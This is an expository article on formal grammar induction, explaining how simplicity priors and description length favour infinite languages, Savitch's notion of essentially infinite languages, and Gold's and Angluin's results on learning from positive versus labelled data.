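# Why learners that prefer simple grammars infer infinite languages from finite data, and what evidence rules out long strings

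## Languages, grammars and the two parts of a Bayesian score

Grammar induction is the task of working out the rules of a language from examples of its sentences. Linguists study it to understand how children learn to speak, and computer scientists study it to build programs that find patterns in text and other sequences. The learner sees only finitely many examples, but the rules must also cover sentences it has not seen. Many sets of rules fit the same examples, so the learner needs a way to choose among them.

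Suppose a learner has seen the strings a, aa and aaa. Both "any number of a's" and "one to three a's" fit them. The first guess covers infinitely many strings the learner has never seen, yet it seems more natural. One reason is that "one to three a's" adds a limit to the same pattern, and the limit takes extra words to state. A learner that prefers short descriptions will therefore lean towards the infinite language. But no string of four or more a's has turned up, which favours the limit. Bayesian statistics puts both considerations on one scale, measured in bits.

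### Strings, languages and grammars

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of those symbols, and a language is any set of strings, with or without meaning. Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), allowed a language to be finite or infinite but required each sentence in it to have finite length. An infinite language therefore has no longest string. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, compare such a language with the integers, which are infinite in number although each one is finite. Adding "John thinks that" to the front of any proposed longest English sentence makes a longer one.

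A grammar is a finite set of rules that specifies a language. It can specify a finite language by listing the strings, but an infinite language needs rules that can apply more than once.

The simplest device with this ability is the finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads symbols, and accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. Two transitions are enough for "one or more a's", with X as the accepting state:

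```
start --a--> X
X     --a--> X
```

The second line is a loop, which the machine can repeat any number of times. *One model for the learning of language* describes a smaller device, with a single state that may emit an a and return to itself; its language also includes the empty string. A machine that has to stop after three a's can track the number of a's only by moving to a new state at each one, so it needs four states, while the unlimited machine needs two.

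Some patterns are beyond every finite-state machine. One is a run of a's followed by exactly as many b's, because a long enough run of a's exhausts any fixed number of states. A context-free grammar can produce this pattern. Its rules rewrite one working symbol at a time, whatever stands on either side, until only symbols of the alphabet remain:

```
S → a S b
S → a b
```

Using the first line twice and then the second gives aaabbb. The first line is a recursive rule, meaning a rule that can reapply to its own output and so generate strings of any length. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, gives the plainest case:

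```
A → A B
A → B
```

Here A becomes AB, then ABB, then BBB, and the string can be made as long as one likes. Chen wrote a program that builds a grammar for English text one rule at a time. Its two basic moves could not create recursion because they defined each new symbol only in terms of older ones, so he added this pair of lines as a third move.

Chomsky already connected recursion with simplicity. He saw no use in setting an upper limit on the length of English sentences, since a grammar without recursive steps would be little better than a list. Linguists assume that languages are infinite, he wrote, "for the purpose of simplifying the description". Fitch and Friederici point to a compromise in which a theorist keeps the recursive rule but limits the memory of the machine that applies it. Such a machine handles long sentences but fails on deeply nested ones, much as people do.

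Describing a finite language as a pattern with a length limit takes far fewer bits than listing its strings. Let N be the limit, the length of the longest string allowed. The limited language is the pattern with this limit, and the unlimited language is the same pattern without it. Stating the limit can take few extra bits. Grünwald notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that a program can specify a number n in roughly log n bits, so a limit of 1,000 adds about ten bits, plus those for the instruction to stop there. The limit can take far more bits to state in a notation without numerals, such as the states of a finite-state machine.

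### Bayes' rule for grammars

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a grammar G after the learner has seen data D:

```
P(G|D) = P(D|G) × P(G) / P(D)
```

The prior, P(G), is the probability of the grammar before any data. The likelihood, P(D|G), is the probability the grammar assigns to the observed strings; if the strings are independent, it is the product of their separate probabilities. The posterior, P(G|D), is the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(D), the overall probability of the data. A learner that only ranks grammars can ignore P(D) because it is the same for every grammar.

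A grammar needs probabilities as well as rules to have a likelihood. Suppose the two-state machine above stops after each a with probability 1/2. It then gives probability 1/2 to a, 1/4 to aa and 1/8 to aaa, which leaves 1/8 for all longer strings. The tail probability is the probability that the unlimited hypothesis gives to strings longer than a limit N, so here it is 1/8 for N = 3. A grammar with that limit can spread this 1/8 over the strings it allows, so it fits a sample of short strings better.

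Fit alone is a bad guide. Chen points out that the grammar with the highest likelihood is simply a list of the sentences in the sample, each with a probability equal to its share of the sample. For a, aa and aaa this is a three-line list with one third on each line. A learner that considered all grammars and went by likelihood alone would never infer an infinite language, so the pull towards infinity has to come from the prior. An equal prior for every grammar is not available, because no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many grammars. Chen uses a simplicity prior:

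```
P(G) = 2^(−l(G))
```

Here l(G) is the length of the grammar's description in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior probability.

With this prior, ranking grammars by Bayes' rule is the same as ranking them by total description length. The learner looks for the grammar with the largest value of P(D|G) × 2^(−l(G)). Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 turns the product into a sum and the largest value into the smallest, so the learner can equally look for the grammar with the smallest value of

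```
l(G) + log2(1/P(D|G))
```

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the grammar. The second is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the grammar, because the best code for an outcome of probability p uses log2(1/p) bits. Chen illustrates this with three tosses of a fair coin and the question of which toss, if any, is the first to land heads. The four possible answers (first, second, third and none) have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the codewords 1, 01, 001 and 000 encode them in one, two, three and three bits. The average is 1.75 bits, compared with two for a code with words of equal length. Choosing the hypothesis with the smallest sum of hypothesis bits and data bits is called the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978.

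The equivalence does not settle which code to use for grammars. Chen gives a toy grammar of three rules for phrases such as "the boat". It takes 272 bits when typed out as text, but 231 in a code that lists the words once and then refers to them by short numbers. Each code corresponds to a different prior. Grünwald regards this as the weak point of the simple two-part method, since a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. The number of bits needed to state a length limit also depends on the code, so whoever designs the notation partly decides how improbable limits are.

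A learner can either use only the most probable grammar or average the predictions of all grammars, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show the difference with a biased coin. If the chance of heads is 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 with probability 1/3, the most probable hypothesis predicts heads with probability 1/3, while the weighted average predicts 4/9. Similarly, a learner may consider the unlimited language the most probable single hypothesis and still give substantial total probability to the many limited ones.

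### Why the grammar that allows everything does not win

The shortest grammar, "any symbols in any order", starts with the biggest advantage and fits every possible sample, but a longer grammar can still beat it by encoding the data in fewer bits. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, imagine a learner who hears "Hi! Bye! Hi! Bye!" without end. A grammar in which the two words occur at random, with equal probability, needs one bit for every word heard, while a grammar that states the alternation needs none. The second grammar is longer, but only by a fixed amount. If it takes twenty more bits to state, the two totals are equal after twenty words, and the second grammar is ahead from then on. Hsu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to English contractions, where "He's taller than she is" is good English and "He is taller than she's"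 is not. A rule that contracts "is" everywhere is shorter, but it assigns probability to sentences that never occur, so the sentences that do occur take more bits to encode.

Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, measured the trade-off on real speech. They took what adults said to a child named Adam, replaced each word with its part of speech, and scored seven hand-built grammars. Their prior treats grammars as written by a random process in which each further choice lowers a grammar's probability, so it works much like a simplicity prior. The scores below, for three of the seven grammars on the full set of 2,336 distinct sentence types, are natural logarithms of probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

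| Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all observed sentence types | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| Any part of speech may follow any other | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Larger context-free grammar | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list has the best fit but by far the worst prior, while the grammar that allows everything has the best prior and the worst fit. The context-free grammar scores much better overall than either. With less data, however, the list scored best on the eight most frequent sentence types, and the grammar that allows everything scored best on sets of 37 and 67 types. An over-general grammar can therefore win until there is enough data for its poor fit to outweigh its better prior.

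This penalty is much milder for unlimited grammars. Perfors and colleagues observe that a recursive grammar loses likelihood on any finite sample because it reserves probability for infinitely many sentences outside the sample, though longer sentences receive exponentially less of it. The grammar that allows everything wastes probability on wrong strings of every length, including short ones, so it loses several bits on almost every sentence. An unlimited grammar with the right pattern wastes only its tail probability. If that is small, the grammar loses a small fraction of a bit per string, and it takes many strings for the total loss to match the bits needed to state the limit.

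### Programs in place of grammars

The same scheme extends from grammars to every pattern that a computer can produce. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and halts, and the corresponding prior gives each program a probability of 2 to the power of minus its length. No program can compute K for every object. Program length depends on the programming language, but only within bounds. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states this as the invariance theorem: there is a universal description method V such that, for any other computable method φ, there is a constant c with K_V(y) ≤ K_φ(y) + c for every object y. The constant depends on φ but not on y, and Chen explains it as the length of an interpreter, a program that runs code written in one language inside another. The constant hardly matters for large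 bodies of data, but Grünwald warns that for small ones the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. The three strings a, aa and aaa are a very small body of data. Chen makes the same point with the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, for which a program that prints the four numbers outright is probably shorter than one that tests for primes. A length limit may add only a few dozen bits to a program, less than the constant between two ordinary programming languages.

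### When a missing string counts as evidence

So far the learner has had only positive data, which are examples of strings in the language. In labelled data, each string is marked as inside or outside the language. A single string of four a's labelled "outside" refutes "any number of a's". Positive data can't refute it, because every string in a length-limited language also belongs to the unlimited one. The only possible evidence for a limit in positive data is the absence of longer strings, and whether that absence counts as evidence depends on how the examples were produced.

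Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, describe two standard assumptions about how examples are chosen. Under strong sampling, examples are drawn at random from the language. If a hypothesis allows |h| equally likely items, each example has probability 1/|h|, so each example favours the smaller of two hypotheses that fit. Under weak sampling, examples come from a process unrelated to the language, and the learner learns only that they belong to it. The likelihood is then the same for every hypothesis that fits, so the ratio between two posteriors stays equal to the ratio between their priors. A learner who initially favours the unlimited language will therefore favour it to the same degree after a million strings of three a's or fewer.

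The sampling assumption here means strong sampling, which lets the learner treat a string's absence as evidence. For an infinite language, the probability of each string cannot be 1/|h|, because infinitely many strings cannot all be equally likely. The probabilities have to shrink as strings grow longer, as they do in the machine that stops with probability one half. Without a sampling assumption, the learner is in the setting of Gold's theorem, a negative result from 1967 about learning from positive data.

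What adults infer from a sentence's absence seems to depend on where they think the sentences came from. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught people an artificial language of three-word sentences with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in the first order and never in the second. Two groups saw the same sentences and learned which were grammatical. One group was told that the grammatical sentences came from an adult speaker of the language, while the other classified sentences one by one and received feedback. When asked about using that verb in the second order, the first group overwhelmingly rejected it, while most of the second group accepted it. The experiment concerned verbs and word order, so it supports the general principle but does not directly test length limits.

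Real samples often lie between the two extremes. Navarro and colleagues model this with a number θ, the probability that an example is a random draw. As a first approximation, n examples then count as θn random draws. If only one string in ten is a random draw, a learner needs roughly ten times as many strings to establish a limit. In their experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed some mixture of the two, though individuals differed greatly.

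Selection can also remove long strings directly. Before scoring their grammars, Perfors and colleagues removed the most complex sentence types from the corpus to keep the computation manageable, including 1,636 sentences with a clause as complement, such as "John thinks that…". A learner who took the remaining corpus for a random sample of English would draw a false conclusion about how far English sentences can nest.

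Even in a random sample, some absences are stronger evidence than others. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* reports two experiments on the prediction that an absence should be stronger evidence the less probable it was. The machine that stops with probability one half produces a string of more than ten a's about once in a thousand draws. A sample of fifty draws will contain no such string about 95% of the time, so their absence is almost no evidence for a limit of ten.

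## Odd-parity strings with a length limit: when the infinite description is shorter

Chomsky's argument for treating languages as infinite depended on how badly the finite alternative works. In English, a sentence containing one pair of linked words, such as "either" and "or", can stand between the words of another pair, such as "if" and "then". A finite-state machine has to keep track of every open pair, and Chomsky showed that a sentence with m such dependencies requires at least 2^m states. Ten levels of nesting therefore require at least 1,024 states, and no finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting. A finite-state grammar could handle nesting up to a fixed limit, but Chomsky dismissed this kind of grammar as little better than a list. He added that a grammar must explain how speakers understand sentences much longer than any they have heard, although a grammar with a high enough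 limit would explain that too.

Kornai (2014), in *Resolving the Infinitude Controversy*, illustrates the argument, which Chomsky repeated in 1957, with a two-state machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads it produces "great-" and tosses again, and on tails it produces "grandfather was a true pioneer" and stops. Barring nine or more repetitions of "great-" would exclude only about one sentence in 500, but the machine would then need at least ten states to count them.

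### Savitch's definition

Such examples leave open which infinite language to compare with a given finite one. In 1993 Savitch, in *Why It Might Pay To Assume That Languages Are Infinite*, settled this with a definition. Fix a class of grammars and a measure of their size, and take a finite language F whose longest string has length N. F is essentially infinite if the class contains a grammar G that meets three conditions, where L(G) is the language that G specifies:

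```
1. L(G) is infinite.
2. L(G) and F contain exactly the same strings of length N or less.
3. G is smaller than every grammar in the class that specifies exactly F.
```

If no grammar meets all three, F is essentially finite.

Without the second condition, nearly every finite language would count as essentially infinite. The one-state machine that accepts every string of 0s and 1s covers any finite set of them and is smaller than almost any exact machine. The second condition rules this machine out because it accepts short strings that F excludes.

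Checking the condition also takes a lot of evidence, because a learner has to know whether each string up to length N is in the language. For binary strings and N = 20, that means more than two million labels. Savitch recognizes this need when he asks a grammar to account for negative as well as positive data. Given those labels and none for longer strings, the limited and unlimited grammars have the same likelihood, so a learner with a simplicity prior chooses the shorter one.

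### Two states against N + 1

Savitch's main example is the set of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, such as 1, 10 and 10110. A machine with two states recognises all of them, however long. It starts in the state "even" and accepts a string if it finishes in "odd":

```
even --0--> even
even --1--> odd
odd  --0--> odd
odd  --1--> even
```

A length limit of N symbols makes the language finite. Savitch's counting lemma states that a machine for a finite language whose longest string has N symbols must have at least N + 1 states. The proof is a pumping argument. A machine reading a longest string is in one state at the start and one after each symbol, which makes N + 1 moments. If it had N states or fewer, it would be in the same state at two of these moments, and the symbols between them would form a loop. The machine would then also accept the string with those symbols repeated, but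 that string has more than N symbols, which contradicts N being the greatest length.

The limited parity language therefore needs at least N + 1 states. When N is 2 or more, this is more than the two states needed without the length limit, so the language is essentially infinite for finite-state machines.

The lemma gives only a lower bound. A deterministic machine, which has at most one move for each symbol in each state, needs 2N states because it has to track both parity and length. It has one state at the start, two after each number of symbols from 1 to N − 1, and one after N symbols, when only odd-parity strings can still be accepted. With a limit of ten, it needs twenty states, compared with two when there is no limit.

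Labels on longer strings can remove this advantage. Suppose the learner also knows that every string of N + 1 to 2N symbols is outside the language. Take two of the 2N states, reached after i and j symbols, with i smaller than j. From the first state, some continuation of N − i symbols completes a string in the language. From the second, the same continuation produces a string of more than N but at most 2N symbols, which the labels exclude. A machine that merged the two states would get one of these strings wrong. Two states reached after the same number of symbols differ in parity, so they cannot be merged either. Every deterministic machine that fits the labels therefore has at least 2N states, whether its language is finite or infinite. With a limit of ten, complete labels up to length twenty are enough to remove the infinite language's advantage.

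### Languages for which the limit is free

Treating a finite language as part of an infinite one does not always shorten its description. Savitch's example is the set of strings wcw, where w is any string of at most n 0s and 1s and c is a marker. The string 011c011 belongs to this set, but 011c010 does not, because the parts before and after c differ.

When the machine reaches the marker, its state must record all of w. Suppose two different strings x and y led to the same state. The machine would then process the rest of the input the same way after either one, so because it accepts ycy, it would also accept xcy. But xcy is not in the language, even though it is no longer than the longest string that is. The machine therefore needs a separate state for each possible w, and a similar argument shows that it needs another for each w followed by the marker. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 possible strings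 w, so the total is 2^(n+2) − 2 states, or 4,094 for n = 10.

That number of states is enough for an exact machine. A machine for an infinite extension cannot use fewer, because the proof uses only strings within the limit. Enforcing the limit adds no states, because storing w already requires enough of them for the machine to stop there.

Almost the same proof covers mirrored strings, in which the second half is w backwards, as in 011c110. They too are essentially finite for finite-state machines. A context-free grammar, however, generates all mirrored strings with three rules:

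```
S → 0 S 0
S → 1 S 1
S → c
```

One way to limit w to n symbols is to replace S with symbols numbered from n down to 0, which takes 3n + 1 rules. Smaller grammars may exist, but Savitch proves that beyond some value of n, every grammar that generates exactly the limited set is larger than the grammar with no limit. The same finite set is then essentially infinite for a linguist who uses context-free grammars but essentially finite for one who uses finite-state machines. Savitch concludes that being essentially infinite is a property of how people view the finite data and need not reflect anything in an underlying infinite language.

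### Why every reasonable notation has such languages

Savitch calls a class of grammars reasonable if it has only finitely many grammars of each size, at least one grammar for an infinite language, and a grammar for every finite language. He proves that every reasonable class has infinitely many essentially infinite languages.

The proof starts from any grammar G of size s that specifies an infinite language. Only finitely many grammars have size s or less. Some of them may specify finite languages, and k is the length of the longest string in those languages. Cutting off the language of G at a length m, high enough to keep at least one string longer than k, gives a finite language. No grammar of size s or less specifies it, because none of their finite languages has a string that long. Every grammar that specifies this finite language exactly is therefore larger than G, although G agrees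 with it on all strings up to length m. Raising m further yields infinitely many such languages.

The argument holds whatever form the grammars take, even if no computer could decide which strings they allow. It also doesn't use the requirement that every finite language have a grammar.

No matching theorem holds for essentially finite languages. Savitch points out that one can design a reasonable class that contains none. One way is to pair each finite language with a second language that adds every string beyond the limit, and to give the second a slightly smaller grammar. The example also shows that a language can be essentially infinite without continuing the pattern a person would expect, because the definition doesn't restrict which strings longer than N the infinite language contains.

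Savitch always found some essentially finite languages in the notations people commonly use. For general-purpose programs, these languages correspond in essence to Kolmogorov's random sequences, which have no description much shorter than a full listing. Membership among the short strings then follows no pattern that the learner could extend to longer ones.

### What a limit costs in different notations

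The definition depends only on which grammar is smaller, but under a simplicity prior the difference in size determines how improbable the length-limited language is. That difference varies greatly with the notation, as the parity language shows.

A finite-state machine counts by moving to new states, so the cost grows at least in proportion to N. A context-free grammar can count by doubling. Let O(k) stand for the odd-parity strings of at most 2^k symbols and E(k) for the even-parity ones:

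```
O(k) → E(k−1) O(k−1)
O(k) → O(k−1) E(k−1)
E(k) → E(k−1) E(k−1)
E(k) → O(k−1) O(k−1)
```

These rules work because any string of up to 2^k symbols splits into two parts of at most 2^(k-1) symbols each, and the parities of the parts determine the parity of the whole. At the lowest level, O(0) becomes 1, and E(0) becomes 0 or the empty string. Each doubling of the limit adds four rules, so the grammar's size grows roughly with log N.

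In a programming language the limit is one more condition. The two lines below, in the language Python, test a string s for odd parity without a limit and with a limit of 10^100:

```
s.count("1") % 2 == 1
s.count("1") % 2 == 1 and len(s) <= 10**100
```

The limit adds 22 characters. In general, a limit of N adds a constant for the comparison plus about K(N) bits, where K(N) is the length of the shortest program that prints N. K(N) is never much more than log N and can be far less. Most numbers below 10^100 take about 332 bits to specify, but 10^100 itself has a very short description.

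| Notation | No limit | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite-state machine | 2 states | 2,048 states | 2 × 10^100 states |
| Context-free grammar | 5 rules | 41 rules | fewer than 2,500 rules |
| Python condition | 21 characters | 19 more characters | 22 more characters |

A learner that uses finite-state machines therefore needs far more evidence to accept a high limit than one that uses programs, even when both start from the same preference for short descriptions. A limit of 10^100 is so improbable under finite-state machines that no realistic amount of data could make up for it. With programs, the same limit adds a few dozen to a few hundred bits to the description, depending on how compact the programming language is. The program-based learner also treats round limits as more probable than most others of similar size, because they have shorter descriptions.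 For example, it can state 10^100 in fewer bits than a typical limit of fifty digits.

Computer scientists exploit the gap to store finite languages. Santean, Campeanu and Yu (2001), in *Minimal Cover-Automata for Finite Languages*, study machines that accept every string in a finite language and may also accept others, provided those are longer than the language's longest string. The smallest such machine is usually smaller than the smallest exact one. *Expected Compression Ratio for DFCA* estimates the average saving over all finite languages and describes one family for which it is very high. For parity with a limit of 1,024, the two-state machine and the stored number 1,024 replace 2,048 states. Someone who stores a language this way knows it is finite and uses the infinite language for convenience.

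### What simplicity shows about real languages

Linguists disagree about whether the infinity of natural languages is a similar convenience. Many have called it a fact. Pullum (2012), in *Applying Logic*, collects examples, including a 2005 statement by Sam Epstein and Norbert Hornstein that no human language "consists of a finite set of sentences". The usual proof is by induction. "Very nice" is grammatical, and adding another "very" to a grammatical phrase of this kind gives another grammatical phrase, so there are infinitely many. Another version of the proof puts "John thinks that" in front of any sentence. Pullum objects that the argument begs the question, since induction over the natural numbers presupposes an infinite supply of phrases. Anyone who believes that English phrases can't exceed a million words will deny that adding "very" to a phrase of that length gives another grammatical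 phrase.

The lack of an obvious stopping point also does not prove that English is infinite. *Semantics and the Number of English Sentences* (1979) considers the series that begins "This is the cat that caught the rat" and continues "that stole the cheese". The series has no clear cut-off, but the set of English sentences may be fuzzy, with longer sentences belonging to it less and less. Corpora do not settle the question either. Kornai found a readable 334-word sentence in a sample of 52,000 sentences from the British National Corpus, whose sentences average 18 words, but a grammar that limits sentences to a thousand words would also allow it.

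Some linguists also argue in a circle, according to *Recursion, Infinity, and Modeling* (2010). They infer that language is infinite because grammars are recursive, and that grammars must be recursive because language is infinite. The paper instead treats infinity as a modelling choice. This is close to Chomsky's original wording, and Savitch likewise says that infinity may be a consequence of method, without claiming that human languages are among his essentially infinite ones. On this view, a linguist can choose an unlimited grammar of English as the best description of the sentences people use without being committed to the existence of sentences a million words long.

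Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz went further in 2010 and argued that a grammar need not take any position on the number of sentences. They favour model-theoretic grammars, which consist of constraints on the structure of individual expressions, such as a requirement that the verb agree with its subject. *Pullum's philosophy of linguistics* (Nefdt 2024) reports their view that such constraints are compatible with any number of sentences, but Nefdt replies that Pullum may be reading too much into this kind of grammar. A linguist can perhaps stay neutral, but a Bayesian learner has to give strings longer than N either some probability or none in order to compute a likelihood. The limited hypothesis gives them none, and the unlimited hypothesis gives them some.

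Kornai accepts that a limit can complicate a grammar but denies that this supports infinity in general. He says the simplicity argument assumes that the language has a repeating construction, and some languages, reportedly including Pirahã, have none. Even in English, a limit sometimes makes the grammar simpler. A rule that lets adjectives attach repeatedly to a noun phrase correctly gives "big white dog", but the same rule for quantifiers would give "every some dog", which the grammar would need a special device to exclude. The unlimited quantifier rule gets short strings in the data wrong, so it fails Savitch's second condition.

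Kornai also doesn't think that an infinite language is a better means of communication. Messages from his "great-grandfather" machine carry 2 bits on average, and about 1.98 after he caps the repetitions. A report of a fair die throw carries 2.585 bits, though there are only six possible messages.

Kornai nevertheless expects most grammars to be infinite, for a reason separate from the extra description a limit requires. A single loop makes a language infinite, and loops are hard to avoid. He treats finite-state machines as random networks of states and transitions, after removing any state that plays no part in accepting a string. He estimates that once these machines have about as many transitions as states, ten more transitions are enough to give 99.9% of them an infinite language.

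## All finite languages plus one infinite language: Gold's theorem

Savitch's definition relies on labels for every short string, which a learner with only positive data does not have. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold showed that such a learner, given as many examples as it needs, can identify every language in the class of all finite languages, but not every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and one infinite language.

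### Texts and learners

Gold's learner starts with a class of possible languages, one of which is the target. It receives a text, an endless list of the target's strings in which each appears at least once. The strings can come in any order and can repeat. Because the list is endless, a text for a finite language has to keep repeating some of its strings forever. After each string, the learner guesses a language and gets no feedback.

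If the text is t1, t2, t3 and so on, a learner is a function φ from the strings seen so far to a guess:

```
g(n) = φ(t1, t2, …, tn)
```

The learner identifies the target in the limit on this text if, from some step m onwards, every g(n) is the same correct hypothesis. It identifies a language if it succeeds on every text for that language, and a class if it identifies every language in the class. The step m can differ from text to text. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) note in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that, in general, no procedure can decide whether the learner has reached its final guess.

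Gold makes no assumption about how strings are sampled. In a text for "any number of a's", aaaa may not appear until after a million shorter strings, so its absence until then is not evidence of a length limit.

The class of all finite languages is identifiable. The learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the target language has appeared, the guess is right and never changes.

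### A text that forces endless changes of mind

Now add one infinite language L, with strings s1, s2, s3 and so on, and suppose that some learner identifies every finite language. The following text defeats it:

1. Present s1 again and again until the learner guesses {s1}. It must do so eventually, because s1 repeated for ever is a text for {s1}.
2. Present s2 again and again until the learner guesses {s1, s2}. This must happen too, because the strings so far, followed by s2 for ever, are a text for {s1, s2}.
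3. Continue in the same way with s3, s4 and all the others.

Each stage ends after finitely many strings, so every string of L eventually appears. No other strings do, so the whole sequence is a text for L. But the learner guesses a new finite language at every stage, so its guess changes infinitely often and never settles on L. Therefore, no learner can identify both L and every finite language.

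The regular languages (those that finite-state machines accept) include every finite language and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify every regular language from texts. The same is true for the larger class of context-free languages.

The languages in the growing sequence can be infinite. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) proves the theorem for any class that contains an endless chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, along with their union. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses sets of integers. For every k, the integers from −k upwards form an infinite set, and the union of these sets is all the integers. A text can be arranged so that the next lower number appears only after the learner guesses "from −k upwards".

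### The simplest consistent hypothesis and the smallest

A small class of languages is enough to show the effect on a learner that prefers short descriptions. This class contains the finite language of strings of one to N a's for every N, plus the infinite language of all strings of one or more a's.

One learner always chooses the simplest hypothesis that fits the strings so far. It chooses the unlimited language and keeps it even when the strings come from a limited language, because positive data cannot refute the unlimited one. Some notations may describe a few limited languages, such as {a}, more briefly than the unlimited language, and the learner may get those right. But only finitely many descriptions are shorter, so the learner is wrong about all but finitely many limited languages.

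Another learner always names the smallest language that fits, which means that it takes the longest string so far as the limit.

| Strings seen so far | Simplest that fits | Smallest that fits |
|---|---|---|
| a | no limit | N = 1 |
| a, aaa | no limit | N = 3 |
| a, aaa, aa | no limit | N = 3 |
| a, aaa, aa, aaaaa | no limit | N = 5 |

If the limit is five, the smallest-language learner is right from the fourth string onwards. If there is no limit, it has to change its guess every time a new longest string appears, which happens infinitely many times.

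Johnson mentions a strategy in which the learner switches to a more restrictive language if the sentences it would exclude fail to turn up within 1,000 examples. Here, the learner would assume that there is no limit, but adopt the longest length so far as the limit whenever 1,000 strings pass without a longer one. It eventually gets every limited language right. It succeeds on the unlimited language only if longer strings keep appearing quickly enough. If each one appears only after 1,001 strings, the learner keeps changing its guess forever. It also fails on ordinary random samples. The machine that stops after each a with probability one half produces more than twenty a's only about once in a million draws, so the gaps between longer strings soon exceed 1,000. Letting the learner wait longer as the strings get longer would help with this machine, but another text can delay its long strings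 even more.

### Telltales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes a learner can identify from texts. Her condition is that every language L in the class has a telltale T, defined as follows:

```
1. T is a finite subset of L.
2. No language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L.
```

When every string of T has appeared, the learner can guess L without fear that the target is some smaller language inside it.

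For the language of strings with one to N a's, the single string of N a's is a telltale, because every smaller language in the class lacks it. The unlimited language has no telltale, because some smaller language in the class also contains any finite set of its strings. If the longest string the learner has seen has M a's, the language with limit M contains every string seen so far.

Lange and colleagues explain why an identifiable language must have a telltale. If a learner identifies L, there must be a finite sequence of strings from L after which no further strings from L change its guess. Otherwise, one could keep extending the text to make the learner change its guess again, as in Gold's proof. The strings in that sequence are a telltale. If another language in the class were a proper subset of L and contained them all, a text for it could start with the same sequence, and the learner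 would wrongly stay with L.

Conversely, a learner that has the telltales can choose the first language in a numbered list of candidates that contains all the strings so far and whose telltale has fully appeared. It never settles on a language that properly contains the target, because that language's telltale includes at least one string outside the target, and that string never appears in a text for the target. For a computable learner, Angluin also required a procedure that lists each telltale's members, though it need not signal when the list is complete.

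The condition also shows that either of two small changes makes the class of a's identifiable. Without the unlimited language, the smallest-language learner identifies every remaining language. The unlimited language can stay if the learner knows that any limit is at most 1,000, because a string of 1,001 a's is then a telltale for it. That class is finite, and Gold proved that every finite class is identifiable. Even so, no fixed number of examples is always enough, because the decisive string can appear arbitrarily late in the text.

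### Labelled data and restricted texts

Labels remove the difficulty. Gold called a source of labelled data an informant, and required it to eventually present every possible string with its label. The learner goes through a numbered list of candidates and names the first that agrees with all the labels so far. As Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, this works because each wrong candidate ahead of the target on the list disagrees with the target about at least one string, and the label for that string eventually arrives. There are only finitely many such candidates, so the target eventually becomes the first candidate that agrees with all the labels.

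The list can be ordered from the shortest description to the longest, so a learner that picks the simplest hypothesis consistent with labelled data succeeds. It starts with the unlimited language and rejects it at the first string of a's marked "outside". How soon that happens depends on the order of the labels. Gold wrote in his abstract (reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) that a learner can identify all context-sensitive languages, a larger class than the context-free ones, from an informant, which labels strings as inside or outside the language, but cannot identify even all regular languages from a text, which presents only strings in the language.

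Even with labels, a computable learner cannot learn every language that has a computable membership test, because no program can list all the tests that always finish without also listing some that don't. Johnson reports that Gold's positive result does extend to the primitive recursive languages. A program can test membership in these using only loops that repeat a number of times fixed before the loop starts, so it always finishes.

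Gold also found one kind of text from which a learner can identify every language, finite or infinite, that a program can list. The text must be the output of a primitive recursive program, and the learner must name its guess by giving a program that lists the language's strings. The learner can then go through a list of primitive recursive programs, looking for one that prints the text in order. Each wrong program eventually prints a string that differs from the text, so the learner settles on a program that prints the whole text, and therefore the whole language.

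This learner relies on regularity in the order of the strings, which ordinary positive data need not have. Gold proved that, on the same texts, no learner can identify all finite languages and one infinite language if it has to name a program that tests membership. A learner can therefore find a correct program for printing the strings and still have no general way to work out whether their length has a limit. The learnability result also fails if any computable process may produce the text, as Johnson's account of the original theorem makes clear.

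### Common misreadings

Learnability in Gold's sense is a property of a class of languages. Any single language, even an infinite one, is learnable on its own, because a learner that always names that language identifies it. Gold's theorem therefore does not imply that infinite languages are unlearnable. Johnson attributes the opposite view to Elman and colleagues, who wrote in 1996 that relative clauses may have the kind of structure that makes a language unlearnable according to Gold. Gold's proof depends only on how the languages in the class overlap, not on the structure of individual sentences.

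Large classes can be learnable too. Johnson's example is an infinite class in which no two languages share a sentence, so one sentence is enough to identify the language. Lange and colleagues describe a less artificial class, the languages generated by patterns built from symbols by joining them together and repeating parts one or more times. Many of these languages are infinite, but Angluin showed that the class is identifiable. A pattern never generates a string shorter than the number of symbols in the pattern, so each string belongs to only finitely many of the languages. If a repeated part may also occur zero times, and the alphabet has at least two symbols, the class is no longer identifiable.

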